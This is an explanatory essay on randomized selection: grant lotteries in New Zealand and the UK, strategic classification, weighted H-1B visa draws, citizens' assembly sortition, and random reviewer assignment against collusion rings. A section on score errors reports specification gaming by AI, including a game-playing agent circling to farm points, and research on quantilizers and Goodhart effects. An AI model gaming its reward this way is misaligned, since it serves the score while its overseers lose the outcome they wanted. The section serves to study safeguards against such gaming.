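| Candidate | Score | 2 × score − 0.6 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20% |
| C | 0.7 | 0.8 | 80% |
| D | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100% |

The chances add up to 2, the number of awards. D wins outright, A loses, and the other award can be decided by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. B wins if the number is below 0.2, and C wins otherwise.

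Now suppose each candidate has three reviewers who use a ten-point scale, and one of B's reviewers raises their score by one point. B's average rises by about 0.04. The program lowers *b* slightly so that the chances still add up to 2. B's chance rises from 20 to about 24 per cent, and C's falls from 80 to about 76 per cent.

The price of this stability is regret, which is the total score of the best possible selection minus the expected total score of the lottery:

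$$R = \text{OPT} - \sum_i p_i u_i$$

Regret, the expected quality a lottery gives up, is one measure of the accuracy it loses. Picking C and D gives a total quality of 1.6, while the lottery's expected total is 1.54, so its regret is 0.06. A flatter slope makes the lottery more stable but increases the regret, as the table shows for the same four candidates. The last column shows the most that one reviewer's point can change one applicant's chance at each slope.

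| Slope | Chances of A, B, C and D | Regret | Limit on the effect of one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 0 percentage points |
| 1 | 15%, 35%, 65%, 85% | 0.21 | 4 percentage points |
| 2 | 0%, 20%, 80%, 100% | 0.06 | 7 percentage points |
| 4 | 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | 0 | 15 percentage points |

With *n* applicants and *k* awards, Goldberg and colleagues prove that regret can never exceed

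$$\frac{k\,(1-k/n)}{4w}$$

so doubling the slope halves the worst possible loss. They also prove that, except at very flat slopes, no equally stable method can lower this limit by more than a fraction *k/n*. If one applicant in ten wins, that is at most 10 per cent.

Regret is calculated as if the reviewers' average were the true quality, so it may overstate the loss when scores are noisy. But a clipped linear lottery can reject a proposal that is clearly better than a winner. If the funder is sure that C is better than B, it may not want B to win one time in five. Stability and ex post validity can conflict, so a funder may have to decide which it cares about more. Goldberg and colleagues have tested their method only on past and simulated reviews, and it is not yet known how panels would behave under it.

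### New Zealand's winners and losers

New Zealand's lottery has turned away few applications. According to Liu and colleagues' figures, panels rejected 308 of the 394 applications made between 2013 and 2019. The other 86 entered the draw, where 56 won and 30 lost. In 2016 and 2018, the council had enough money to fund every application in the draw.

The draw did allow a rare test of whether grants make researchers more productive. Researchers who win ordinary grants often publish more than those who don't, but this may be because funders pick stronger researchers. In a lottery, only luck separates the winners from the losers. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 of the New Zealand researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as much as losers (95 per cent credible interval 0.67 to 1.39), and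 their work received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). The study was too small to rule out either a one-third drop in publications or an increase of almost 40 per cent.

This experiment measured the effect of receiving a grant, not the effect of using a lottery, because both groups had passed the same panels and entered the same draw. To learn whether lotteries lead to better or worse funded research than panels do, a funder would have to randomly assign some applications to a lottery and others to an ordinary panel ranking. None of the funders discussed here did so.

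Liu and colleagues also surveyed the applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63 per cent found the lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25 per cent did not. Only 40 per cent wanted lotteries for other types of grant, and 37 per cent opposed them. Ten respondents suggested that other schemes should fund outstanding applications directly and draw lots only among the rest.

Applicants' opinions of the lottery depended on their results. Among applicants from 2013 to 2018, 78 per cent of winners approved of it, compared with 44 per cent of those the panels had rejected. Winners were also much more likely to reply, so weighting each group by its real size would lower support among these applicants from 55 to about 50 per cent. The 2019 applicants are better evidence, because 68 per cent of them replied and they did so before they knew their results. About 74 per cent of these respondents approved.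 Only five people who had lost in the draw itself took part, and none of them wanted lotteries for other grants.

### Who applied and who won

The British Academy has used a lottery for its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000, since 2022. Its fellows check whether each application is good enough, and the roughly 60 per cent that pass enter a draw. After the first year, the Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported that applicants from Black, Asian and other ethnic backgrounds had received 27 per cent of awards, up from 18 per cent, but warned that later rounds might differ. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) gives the figures for the first three years.

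| Background | Applications before | Applications after | Awards before | Awards after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% | 19% | 11% | 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% | 4% | 2% | 3% |

Most of the change seems to come from who applied. Asian applicants' share of awards was about 85 per cent of their share of applications before the lottery and about 89 per cent after it, a difference that rounding could explain. If that ratio had stayed at 85 per cent, the rise in their share of applications alone would have lifted their share of awards from 11 to 16 per cent.

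The lottery may have encouraged these people to apply, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that. The total number of applicants also rose by about 70 per cent, and publicity about the trial or a lack of money elsewhere could have contributed to the increase. The British Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years were too short to judge the research. In the 2025–26 round, it received more than 1,200 applications and funded 244.

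Other funders report similar changes with the same weakness. Before the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany introduced a partial lottery in 2017, women submitted one in six of the proposals it approved. With the lottery, they submitted one in four, which matched their share of applicants.

NERC's analysis is more informative because it separates the effect of the draw from the effects of other changes. NERC compared 605 applications under its earlier schemes with 605 under the new one. Men, white applicants and people without a declared disability had higher success rates under both. The gaps were smaller under the new scheme, but chance could explain the reduction.

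NERC then calculated what other draws among the same proposals would have produced. A typical draw would have left gaps of about 4 percentage points by sex, 12 by ethnicity and 8 by disability. The actual gaps were 2, 9 and 7, so part of the apparent improvement was luck. Even a draw among all the fundable proposals would have done little to close the gaps. NERC explains that a draw can't remove bias from the scores used to decide who enters it.

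### Did reviewers save time?

Funders often justify lotteries by saying that panels no longer have to argue about nearly identical proposals, but none of the funders discussed here has published a measurement of the reviewer hours saved. The British Academy wanted its trial to reduce the burden on reviewers, and the director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps to pay for the grants, says that it did, but neither gives a figure. The academy's fellows still have to assess every application, and with 70 per cent more applications, they would have to spend about 40 per cent less time on each to keep their total workload the same. NERC describes the saving only as a possible benefit.

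A lottery can't save panels much time if they rarely use it. In the Swiss fellowship scheme, panels used it for only 8 of 134 applications, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*.

Applicants don't seem to save much time either. In New Zealand, 75 per cent of respondents said the lottery made no difference to how long they spent on their application, and 16 per cent said they spent less. The median time spent was ten days. Liu and colleagues suggest that applicants work just as hard because they still have to convince a panel before entering the draw.

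A German funder avoided this problem by holding the lottery first. Applicants to the Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education described their idea in no more than 1,500 characters, and the foundation drew 500 of them to submit full proposals for review. This limits the reviewers' work however many people apply, but a brilliant idea can be eliminated before any reviewer reads it. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) estimate a lower economic cost in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*. Women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’*, but this too is a before-and-after comparison.

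UK Research and Innovation, Britain's largest public funder, has chosen other ways to save time. In September 2026, it announced eight measures to deal with a flood of applications that some people attribute partly to AI. None is explicitly a lottery. They include limits on applications, initial screening by staff and AI-assisted assessment (Salmon, 2026, *The challenges of grant assessment reform*).

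## Does chance stop people from gaming an automated selection?

Once applicants know how a model selects people, some will change the data it uses without changing anything about themselves. For example, a student can retake an entrance exam until they get a good score without being any better prepared for university. Researchers call this problem strategic classification. In their models, an institution publishes a rule, and each applicant decides whether it is worth changing the features that the rule uses. The simplest models assume that these changes never make anyone better qualified.

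### A cutoff and a slope

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with scores from 1 to 100. Applicants with a true score of 50 or more are qualified, and the burden of faking each point equals a third of the value of a place. Suppose one person applies at each true score.

If the cutoff is 50, applicants who score 48 and 49 fake higher scores to get in. An applicant at 47 gains nothing by faking, because it would use up the full value of a place. Raising the cutoff to 52 keeps out everyone who is unqualified, but applicants at 50 and 51 then have to fake their scores to get places they deserved anyway.

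A gradual rule could instead give an applicant who scores 49 a one in three chance and an applicant who scores 50 a two in three chance, while accepting everyone who scores higher and rejecting everyone who scores lower. Faking one more point then adds at most a one in three chance of a place but takes effort equal in value to a third of a place, so nobody gains by faking.

| Rule | Expected mistakes | Effort wasted by qualified applicants, in places | Total |
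|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 50 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Cutoff at 52 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradual | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The gradual rule leads to more mistakes than the higher cutoff. It is better only if the effort of qualified applicants counts as a loss.

It also works only because faking takes effort or money. Suppose there is one applicant at each whole-number score, and applicants can add up to five points for free, but an official would notice a bigger lie. With a cutoff at 50, the five unqualified people scoring 45 to 49 lie, and each goes from no chance to a certain place. Now let the chance rise by 5 percentage points per point, from zero at 40 to 100 per cent at 60, much as in a clipped linear lottery. A lie now adds at most 25 percentage points to a person's chance, but 24 people gain from lying, those with scores from 36 to 59. The total reward for lying is still five places, spread over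 more people.

### Noise and commitment

Braverman and Garg prove a general version of the first result for a single score. They define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste. They assume that lowering a score is free and that faking in two steps is never cheaper than faking in one. Under these conditions, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to fake. The proof takes any most efficient rule *f* and builds a new one:

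$$g(x) = \max_y \{f(y) - c(x,y)\}$$

Here *c(x,y)* is the cost of moving from score *x* to score *y*. The new rule gives each applicant the best chance they could have reached by faking, minus the cost of doing so. They then gain nothing by faking, and efficiency is at least as high as before.

Under such a rule, no improvement raises an applicant's chance of selection enough to make faking it worthwhile. The easier it is to fake improvements, the less the chance can rise with the score, and Braverman and Garg prove that the best possible efficiency never rises when faking gets easier. If faking took no effort or money, the rule would have to give everyone the same chance, and the score would be useless.

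Randomizing can also improve accuracy when an institution can't raise the bar any further. Suppose there are only two possible scores, half the applicants have each, and only the high scorers are qualified. A low scorer can fake a high score by giving up the equivalent of half the value of a place. Under any fixed rule, low scorers fake whenever faking gets them in, so every applicant gets the same decision and the rule is right half the time. Accepting all high scorers and giving each low scorer a 50 per cent chance removes the reason to fake and is right 75 per cent of the time.

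But once applicants have honestly revealed their scores, the institution is tempted to drop the lottery and accept only the high scorers. Applicants who expect this will fake their scores after all. Braverman and Garg prove that every randomized rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule has this weakness, so the institution has to commit to following the lottery. When several colleges compete for students, each has even less reason to stick to a lottery for the good of the others.

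They suggest making the measurement noisier instead. If an exam gave half the low scorers a high mark by luck, a plain cutoff would also be right 75 per cent of the time, and the college would have no better information to use instead. In another constructed example, faking is harder for one of two equally qualified groups. A single cutoff serves the smaller group worse, whether that group finds faking harder or easier, because the institution sets the cutoff to suit the larger one. Enough noise discourages faking in both groups and makes the decisions equally accurate for each.

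Real models use many features, and *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) extends the idea to such models. In its example, an institution publishes two decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions, and tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which tree applies. Someone who can change enough to satisfy only one tree gets a 50% chance of acceptance instead of a certainty, and may decide that it isn't worth the effort. Someone whom one tree already accepts may settle for that 50% chance.

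With simulated applicants on three datasets, the best pair of trees beat the best single tree by up to 13 percentage points of accuracy for card fraud, 8 for credit and 15 for houses, depending on how hard it was to fake. The pair had no advantage when faking was so hard that hardly anyone did it, or so easy that everyone did it and both methods did no better than guessing. Using more than two trees added little.

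An institution might prefer to keep one good model and hide it. Geary and Gouk found that this worked at least as well as the coin toss at first, but the advantage disappeared once applicants had pooled about 100 results, whereas pooling can't reveal the next coin toss. The coin toss still works only if applicants believe that it really takes place, which may require audited or publicly verifiable randomness.

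Announcing the result of the draw is sometimes better than hiding it. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) considers an institution that has to learn its rule from one applicant at a time. If applicants respond before they know which rule the institution has drawn, its excess mistakes may keep growing in proportion to the number of applicants. If the institution announces the drawn rule first, its excess mistakes per applicant can fall towards zero.

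### When the score itself is wrong

Even when no one fakes a score, a model may rate a few strange cases far too highly, and an institution that picks the highest scores out of thousands will tend to pick those cases. AI systems that search for the action with the best score have the same problem. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, mentions a program in a boat-racing game that learned to circle endlessly to hit one boost, because that earned more points than finishing the race.

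Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different kind of decision-maker, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it starts with a base distribution, such as how likely a person would be to take each action. It then sorts the actions by score and draws one at random from the top fraction *q*, so a *q* of 0.1 means the top 10 per cent.

If *D(a)* is the base probability of an action and *Q(a)* is the probability that the quantilizer picks it, then

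$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{harm}] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[\text{harm}]$$

When *q* is 0.1, no action is more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. If people would take some disastrous action once in 10,000 tries, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 1,000, whereas a program that maximizes the score might take it every time.

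A lottery among the top scorers protects against gaming when few applicants fake their scores, but it fails when faking is common. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten places and ten of them have faked nearly perfect scores. Picking the highest scores gives all ten places to fakers, while drawing ten winners at random from the top 100 gives fakers one place on average. But if 100 applicants fake their scores, they can fill the whole top 100, and the draw then offers no protection.

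Taylor's bound assumes that harm can't be negative. Carey restates this by splitting an action's true value into the visible score and a hidden part. If the hidden part can be very bad but never good, and its average harm is at most *k* in the base distribution, its average harm is at most *k/q* under the quantilizer. No other strategy has a better guarantee. Without a limit on how good the hidden part can be, this guarantee disappears, and the only strategy that still has one is to copy the base distribution exactly. Ordinary behaviour might look safe on average only because a few very good actions made up for many terrible ones, and the top 10 per cent might contain only the terrible ones.

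Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score differed from the real goal. They beat a score-maximizing program in all three. Compared with imitating human players, they did clearly better only in a game about a hopping robot and somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. MIRI notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the base distribution and behave poorly when the same situation repeats.

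A more common safeguard lets an AI system maximize its score but penalizes it for moving away from a base model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that this works if huge errors in the score are rare enough. If they are more common, a system can reach an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than the base model. Because the penalty applies to the average departure from the base model, it can let a few rare actions become enormously more likely. A quantilizer rules this out. In the score models that Kwa and colleagues measured, huge errors seemed to be rare enough for the penalty to work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a formal model, that a capable enough maximizer of an imperfect score causes a catastrophe unless the score contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. In that model, a system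 can improve on the status quo if its capability is limited enough.

### Buying more tickets

People can also learn the rules of a lottery, and the easiest way to game one is to enter more than once. The American H-1B visa lets employers hire foreign workers temporarily for specialist jobs. Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with American master's degrees or higher, and the government holds a lottery when demand exceeds those limits. Since 2020, employers have entered with a short electronic registration for each worker, and only the winners file a full petition.

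At first, each registration was a separate ticket, so a worker registered by several companies had several chances. If one ticket has a 15 per cent chance of winning, five tickets have about a 56 per cent chance of at least one win, and the extra tickets lower the chances of everyone who has only one. In February 2024, the government began to count each person once, however many companies had registered them.

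The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) then turned the draw into a weighted lottery, starting with the registrations of March 2026. The department sorts jobs into four wage levels and gives workers one entry in the draw at the lowest level, rising to four at the highest. The aim is to favour highly skilled and highly paid workers without shutting out the rest.

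Each level depends on how a salary compares with others in the same occupation and area, which creates new ways to cheat. People who commented on the draft rule predicted that employers would relabel jobs as occupations with lower typical pay, and one suggested that a manager could be listed as an industrial engineer. Others expected employers to register a worker in a town with low wages, where an ordinary salary counts as a high one, and move the worker to a city after the draw.

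The department's main defence is to count the lowest of the wage levels when several companies register the same worker or a job involves several places. The petition must match the registration, and officials can reject a subsequent petition, case by case, if they conclude that a lower wage or a new location was part of an attempt to improve the odds. An employer who really moves a job to a cheaper area can keep the advantage, so the rule may change where people work as well as who is selected.

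H-1B registrations fell from 344,000 to 212,000 in the first weighted season, and nearly 40 per cent were selected, according to *美国H-1B新政* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Only 17.7 per cent of those selected were at the lowest wage level, and the share with an American master's degree or higher rose from 57 to 71.5 per cent. By July, the government had enough petitions and ruled out a second draw, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B visa update* (2026).

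The wage weights alone can't explain the fall, because President Trump had also imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B workers from abroad. A federal judge struck it down in June, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Judge strikes down $100K H1-B visa fee*. In September, while the litigation continued, Trump extended the restriction through 2027 and cited a 92 per cent drop in registrations by outsourcing firms, according to WBAP's *H-1B Outsourcing Registrations Take A 92% Hit* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a separate fee of $103,265 on every petition under the cap, including those for workers already in the country.

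### Claiming a rarer trait

Citizens' assemblies give people a different reason to lie. An algorithm draws a panel to fit quotas for traits that volunteers report themselves, such as sex, education and political views. Volunteers from groups that rarely volunteer are much more likely to be chosen.

Suppose 200 people volunteer for a panel of 20, half of whom must have no degree. If 180 volunteers have degrees, each of them has about a 6 per cent chance of selection, while each of the other 20 has a 50 per cent chance. A graduate who claims to have no degree raises their chance from 6 to about 48 per cent. No algorithm can prevent this, because the quota requires choosing ten people from a group that now has 21 members.

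The algorithm matters more when quotas overlap and many different panels would satisfy them. Leximin, a widely studied method, makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Nash maximizes the product of everyone's chances. Bailey Flanigan and colleagues showed that volunteers can game both methods by lying. According to the summary in *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), a liar's chance can rise by almost 100 percentage points as the pool of volunteers grows. A coalition can also lie to lower someone else's chance or to win extra seats for a group it favours.

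*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* describes a better defence, Minimax, which makes the highest chance of selection for any volunteer as low as the quotas allow, so lying can't raise anyone's chance by much. But *Maximally Random Sortition* argues that a closely related method, which minimizes the largest departure from equal chances, typically leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. It proposes choosing the most random lottery that meets the quotas, and proves that this resists manipulation as well as possible under similar assumptions.

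Organizers can also check some answers, such as a volunteer's age, against documents. They have no comparable way to prove that a volunteer leans right. Quotas on traits that nobody can verify encourage people to lie, so organizers should use as few of them as they can.

### When applications cost almost nothing

If every application has the same chance, people have a reason to apply as long as the chance multiplied by the value of winning exceeds the cost of applying. With *k* places worth *V* each and a cost of *c*, applications can grow until there are

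$$n = \frac{kV}{c}$$

In the British Academy's 2025–26 small grants round, about one application in five won up to £10,000, so an application was worth about £2,000 at most. If AI cut the cost of a passable application to £200, applying could remain worthwhile until there were about ten times as many applications. The number of eligible researchers would cap the increase below that. Applications must also pass a quality check to enter the draw, but AI-written text makes that check easier to pass.

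Recent application numbers fit the idea that cost matters but don't isolate the effect of AI. The growth in applications to the British Academy and UK Research and Innovation may have other causes as well. H-1B registrations fell by 38 per cent in the year when the government both reduced low-paid workers' chances of selection and made some visas much more expensive.

Limiting each person to one entry is the cheapest remedy, and the H-1B rules show that an institution can do this without making anyone pay more. The limit stops people from improving their odds with extra entries, but it does nothing about new applicants who apply with AI's help. Capping the number of applications from each university would hold down the total, but university officials would then choose who applies, and they may have favourites.

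Any limit on entries per person needs an identity check, or one applicant can enter under ten names. The check doesn't show whether an applicant's claims are true or who wrote the application.

Fees can deter extra applications, but they have to be large compared with the prize. Registering a worker for the H-1B lottery costs $215, according to *H-1B 2027 registration alert*. At odds of 15 per cent, an extra entry would be worth buying if the employer valued the visa at more than about $1,400, so this fee alone would not have stopped multiple entries. A fee of $100,000 surely discourages frivolous applications, but it also selects employers by their ability to pay. For grants, a deposit that the funder returns to everyone who passes the quality check would be fairer, though still a burden for applicants without spare cash.

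An institution can also check only the winners after the draw, which keeps the work manageable however many people apply. The penalty for lying then has to be more than losing the place. An employer who falsely claims the highest H-1B wage level instead of the lowest is almost four times as likely to win. If the only risk were losing the visa, lying would still improve the employer's chances unless officials caught nearly three out of four false claims among the winners. Employers register under penalty of perjury, which can deter lying even if officials catch far fewer cases, provided prosecutors are willing to bring charges.

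## Does random assignment of reviewers prevent collusion?

Applicants can also improve their chances by influencing who judges them. AI conferences are vulnerable to this because many reviewers have their own papers under review. In August 2026, AAAI (2026), which runs one of the largest AI conferences, warned that people seemed to be making pacts outside the reviewing system to review each other's papers.

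Random assignment makes such pacts harder to carry out without leaving the verdict itself to chance.

### How a ring gets the papers it wants

AAAI's 2022 conference had 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers, far too many to match by hand. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, describe how conferences automate the job. Reviewers bid on papers, which means that they say how much they want to review each one. A program also compares each paper's text with the reviewer's past publications and checks whether their subject areas overlap. It then combines all this into a score for every pair of reviewer and paper. NeurIPS used this formula in 2016:

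$$S = \frac{T + K}{2}\cdot 2^{B}$$

Here *T* is the text similarity, *K* is the overlap in subject areas and *B* is the bid. Raising a bid by one point doubles the score. The program picks the assignment with the highest total score in which every paper has enough reviewers, no reviewer has too many papers and no reviewer gets a paper they have a conflict of interest with.

A collusion ring is a group of reviewers who bid on each other's papers and then recommend accepting them. Other dishonest reviewers bid on a paper to reject it, a practice called torpedo reviewing.

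Bids can strongly influence which papers a reviewer is assigned. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated a dishonest reviewer at the ICLR 2018 conference who bid for one paper and against all the others. The reviewer with the eighth-highest text similarity to a paper never got it without bidding, but could always get it with this strategy. Even the reviewer ranked hundredth got it more than a quarter of the time.

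Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CABAL*, measured how collusion affects reviews as well as assignments. They simulated a conference with 100 papers, in which a language model played 140 reviewers. The colluders worked in groups of two or three and targeted only papers that matched their expertise. The share of targeted papers with at least one ally as a reviewer rose from 28 to 30 per cent when the colluders bid honestly to between 72 and 77 per cent when they coordinated their bids. On a ten-point scale, allies scored these papers about two points higher than the honest reviewers did, which raised a paper's average by almost 0.9 points.

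### Capping every pair's chance

Jecmen and colleagues' defence is to limit the chance that any particular reviewer gets any particular paper. The organizers choose a cap *q*, and a program then finds the best chances that respect it by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem:

$$\max_F \sum_{r,p} S_{rp}F_{rp} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r F_{rp}=\ell, \quad \sum_p F_{rp}\le k, \quad 0\le F_{rp}\le q$$

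$F_{rp}$ is the chance that reviewer *r* gets paper *p*, and $S_{rp}$ is the pair's score. Each paper needs $\ell$ reviewers, and no reviewer can take more than *k* papers.

Suppose three reviewers take one paper each and the cap is one half. Ruth has promised to help the author of paper 1. Her honest score for it is 0.4, but she raises it to 0.8 by bidding. The table shows each reviewer-paper pair's score, followed by its chance of being assigned under the cap.

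| Reviewer | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.8 (50%) | 0.5 (50%) | 0.2 (0%) |
| Sam | 0.6 (50%) | 0.4 (0%) | 0.2 (50%) |
| Tara | 0.3 (0%) | 0.2 (50%) | 0.6 (50%) |

If Ruth hadn't bid, the best assignment would have given paper 1 to Sam, paper 2 to Ruth and paper 3 to Tara, for a total score of 1.7. Her bid makes it better to give her paper 1 and Sam paper 2, for a total of 1.8. Without a cap, she is therefore certain to get her friend's paper.

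With the cap, the program still has to turn the chances into an actual assignment. Drawing each pair separately could give one paper two reviewers and another none, so the program moves probability around a loop. If it raises Ruth's chance of getting paper 1, it has to lower her chance of paper 2, raise Tara's chance of paper 2, lower Tara's chance of paper 3, raise Sam's chance of paper 3 and lower Sam's chance of paper 1. Here a coin toss decides whether the program makes these changes or the opposite ones, and it continues until all six chances are 0 or 100 per cent. Either Ruth gets paper 1, Tara paper 2 and Sam paper 3, or Sam gets paper 1, Ruth paper 2 and Tara paper 3.

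At a real conference, one loop may settle only a single pair, so the program repeats the step many times. Each time, it weights the coin so that every pair's overall chance stays the same. If it can move the chances by $\alpha$ in one direction and $\beta$ in the other, it picks the first direction with probability $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$.

The cap cuts Ruth's chance of getting paper 1 from 100 to 50 per cent, but it also lowers the expected total score from 1.8 to 1.45. Part of the loss occurs because Tara, who is honest, now gets the paper she knows best only half the time.

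### What the cap costs

A large conference should lose less than this, because it has more good reviewers for each paper. Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on ICLR 2018 data with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. With a cap of one half, it kept 90.8 per cent of the best possible total score, a loss of 9.2 per cent. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) cites the same work for a loss of 5 to 15 per cent, but that range does not appear in the main text of Jecmen and colleagues' paper. The loss depends on both the cap and the conference, so 9.2 per cent applies only to this case.

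These scores only predict how good a review will be. Saveski and colleagues looked at the reviews themselves, from AAAI 2022 and a small workshop, both of which used capped assignment. Because assignment was randomized, some reviewers got papers that the highest-scoring assignment would have given to someone else. To estimate what another assignment method would have produced, the researchers weighted each review by how likely its reviewer and paper were to be paired under that method, relative to the real one. If a pair had a 25 per cent chance under the real method and a 50 per cent chance under the alternative, its review counted twice.

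In the study, randomization reduced review quality only very slightly, as measured by how much expertise and confidence reviewers said they had. A reviewer can feel confident and still be wrong, so the actual effect on quality may be different.

The same data suggested that giving more weight to text similarity leads to better reviews. This would also reduce the influence of bids, but *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024) shows that colluders can manipulate text similarity too. The cap, however, limits a pair's chance of being matched whichever input somebody has manipulated.

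### Spreading the chances more evenly

The original method can produce assignments that are less random than they could be at the same match quality. Suppose three reviewers are equally good matches for three papers. With a cap of one half, the linear program may give each paper a 50 per cent chance of going to each of two reviewers and no chance of going to the third. Giving all three reviewers a one in three chance would keep the same match quality and be harder to predict, but the program scores the two solutions equally.

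Xu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment*, solve this by making each extra bit of probability on the same pair worth less than the one before. One version replaces the chance *F* in the total score with

$$f(F) = F - \beta F^2$$

where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If all the scores are 1, two reviewers with a 50 per cent chance each contribute $1-\beta/2$, while three reviewers with a one in three chance each contribute $1-\beta/3$. The program therefore prefers the more even spread.

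With bids from AAMAS 2015, this method made assignments more random without lowering their quality or raising the highest assignment probability of any reviewer-paper pair. On ICLR 2018 data, it also spread the probabilities more widely, but the highest one rose by 2 percentage points. AAAI has described an assignment algorithm that combines a cap with this kind of function and extra terms to discourage collusion.

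Spreading probability evenly gives less protection once somebody has distorted the scores. If one of the three reviewers doubles their score by bidding, the program shifts probability back to that reviewer, limited only by the cap.

The cap also applies to each pair of reviewer and paper separately. If four members of a ring each have a 50 per cent chance of reviewing a friend's paper, an average of two will get it, and two is a majority of its three reviewers. Organizers can set lower caps for suspicious pairs, and Jecmen and colleagues' method can also stop reviewers from the same institution from reviewing the same paper. In a test with groups of 15 reviewers, this rule did not make the assignments any worse than the cap alone did. But organizers can use these options only if they know who is connected to whom.

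### Why bids rarely give a ring away

If organizers could identify colluders from their bids, they could block them and give everyone else the best match. In *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is possible. They added artificial collusion rings to two sets of bids, one from a real conference and one partly synthetic, and ran several fraud-detection algorithms on them.

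Even when ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the group that the best detection algorithm flagged had an average overlap of only 31 per cent with the true ring, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. Rings that escaped detection still reviewed up to 30 per cent of their members' papers in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. Up to 54 and 35 per cent of colluders, respectively, had at least one paper reviewed by another member of their ring.

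Colluders are hard to detect from their bids, partly because honest specialists in the same field also bid on each other's papers. Zhou and colleagues ran into this problem with simulated reviewers. One algorithm found 16 of the 18 colluders but flagged 89 people in total. A stricter one flagged about four people, three of whom were colluders, and missed the other 15. A conference that punished everyone the first algorithm flagged would damage the reputations of dozens of honest researchers. Randomization avoids this danger because it doesn't require accusing anyone.

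### Strangers who trade reviews

Colluders used to be mainly colleagues who already trusted each other. Xing and Brian describe reviewers who now look for partners in WhatsApp and Telegram groups and on X. In their game-theoretic model of two strangers, one posts an offer, they exchange the identifiers of their papers, each bids on the other's paper, and each writes a favourable review if the bid succeeds.

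If the partners did this only once, the arrangement would fail. By the time a colluder writes the review, it can no longer affect what the partner writes about the colluder's own paper. A dishonest review takes effort and risks punishment, so a selfish colluder would write an honest one. Both partners can predict this, so neither has a reason to bid or even to answer the post, however valuable an acceptance is.

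Repetition can sustain the deal. Authors always see their reviews, so they know whether a partner who got their paper kept the promise. Conference deadlines come every few months, and members of the group can warn each other about cheats. Collusion is then sustainable if

$$\delta \ge \frac{d\pi + c_e}{b} + \frac{c_b}{\rho b}$$

The variables are:

- $\delta$, how much a colluder values the next round, including the chance that the partnership lasts that long
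- *b*, the value of receiving a favourable review
- *d*, the chance that the conference detects a dishonest review
- $\pi$, the cost of the punishment
- $c_e$, the effort of writing a convincing dishonest review
- $c_b$, the cost of using up a bid
- $\rho$, the chance that the bid succeeds

AI makes collusion easier to sustain by reducing $c_e$. A cap on assignment makes it harder by reducing $\rho$, but the formula implies that this effect is small if bidding takes little effort. Xing and Brian assume that $\delta$ is 0.85, that punishment is five times as bad as a favourable review is good, and that the effort of a bid is equivalent to 2 per cent of the value of such a review. The table shows how often the conference would have to detect dishonest reviews to make collusion collapse under these assumptions. The 67 and 31 per cent chances are for the strongest attack in their simulation,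 without a cap and with a cap of 0.35 respectively.

| How the colluder writes the review | Bid succeeds 67% of the time | Bid succeeds 31% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| With AI | 14.8% | 14.1% |
| The paper's author drafts it | 16.4% | 15.7% |

Halving the chance of success lowers the required detection rate by less than one percentage point, while AI assistance raises it by more than six. If a conference relies only on a cap, the deal may therefore still be worthwhile for both partners, even though it succeeds less often.

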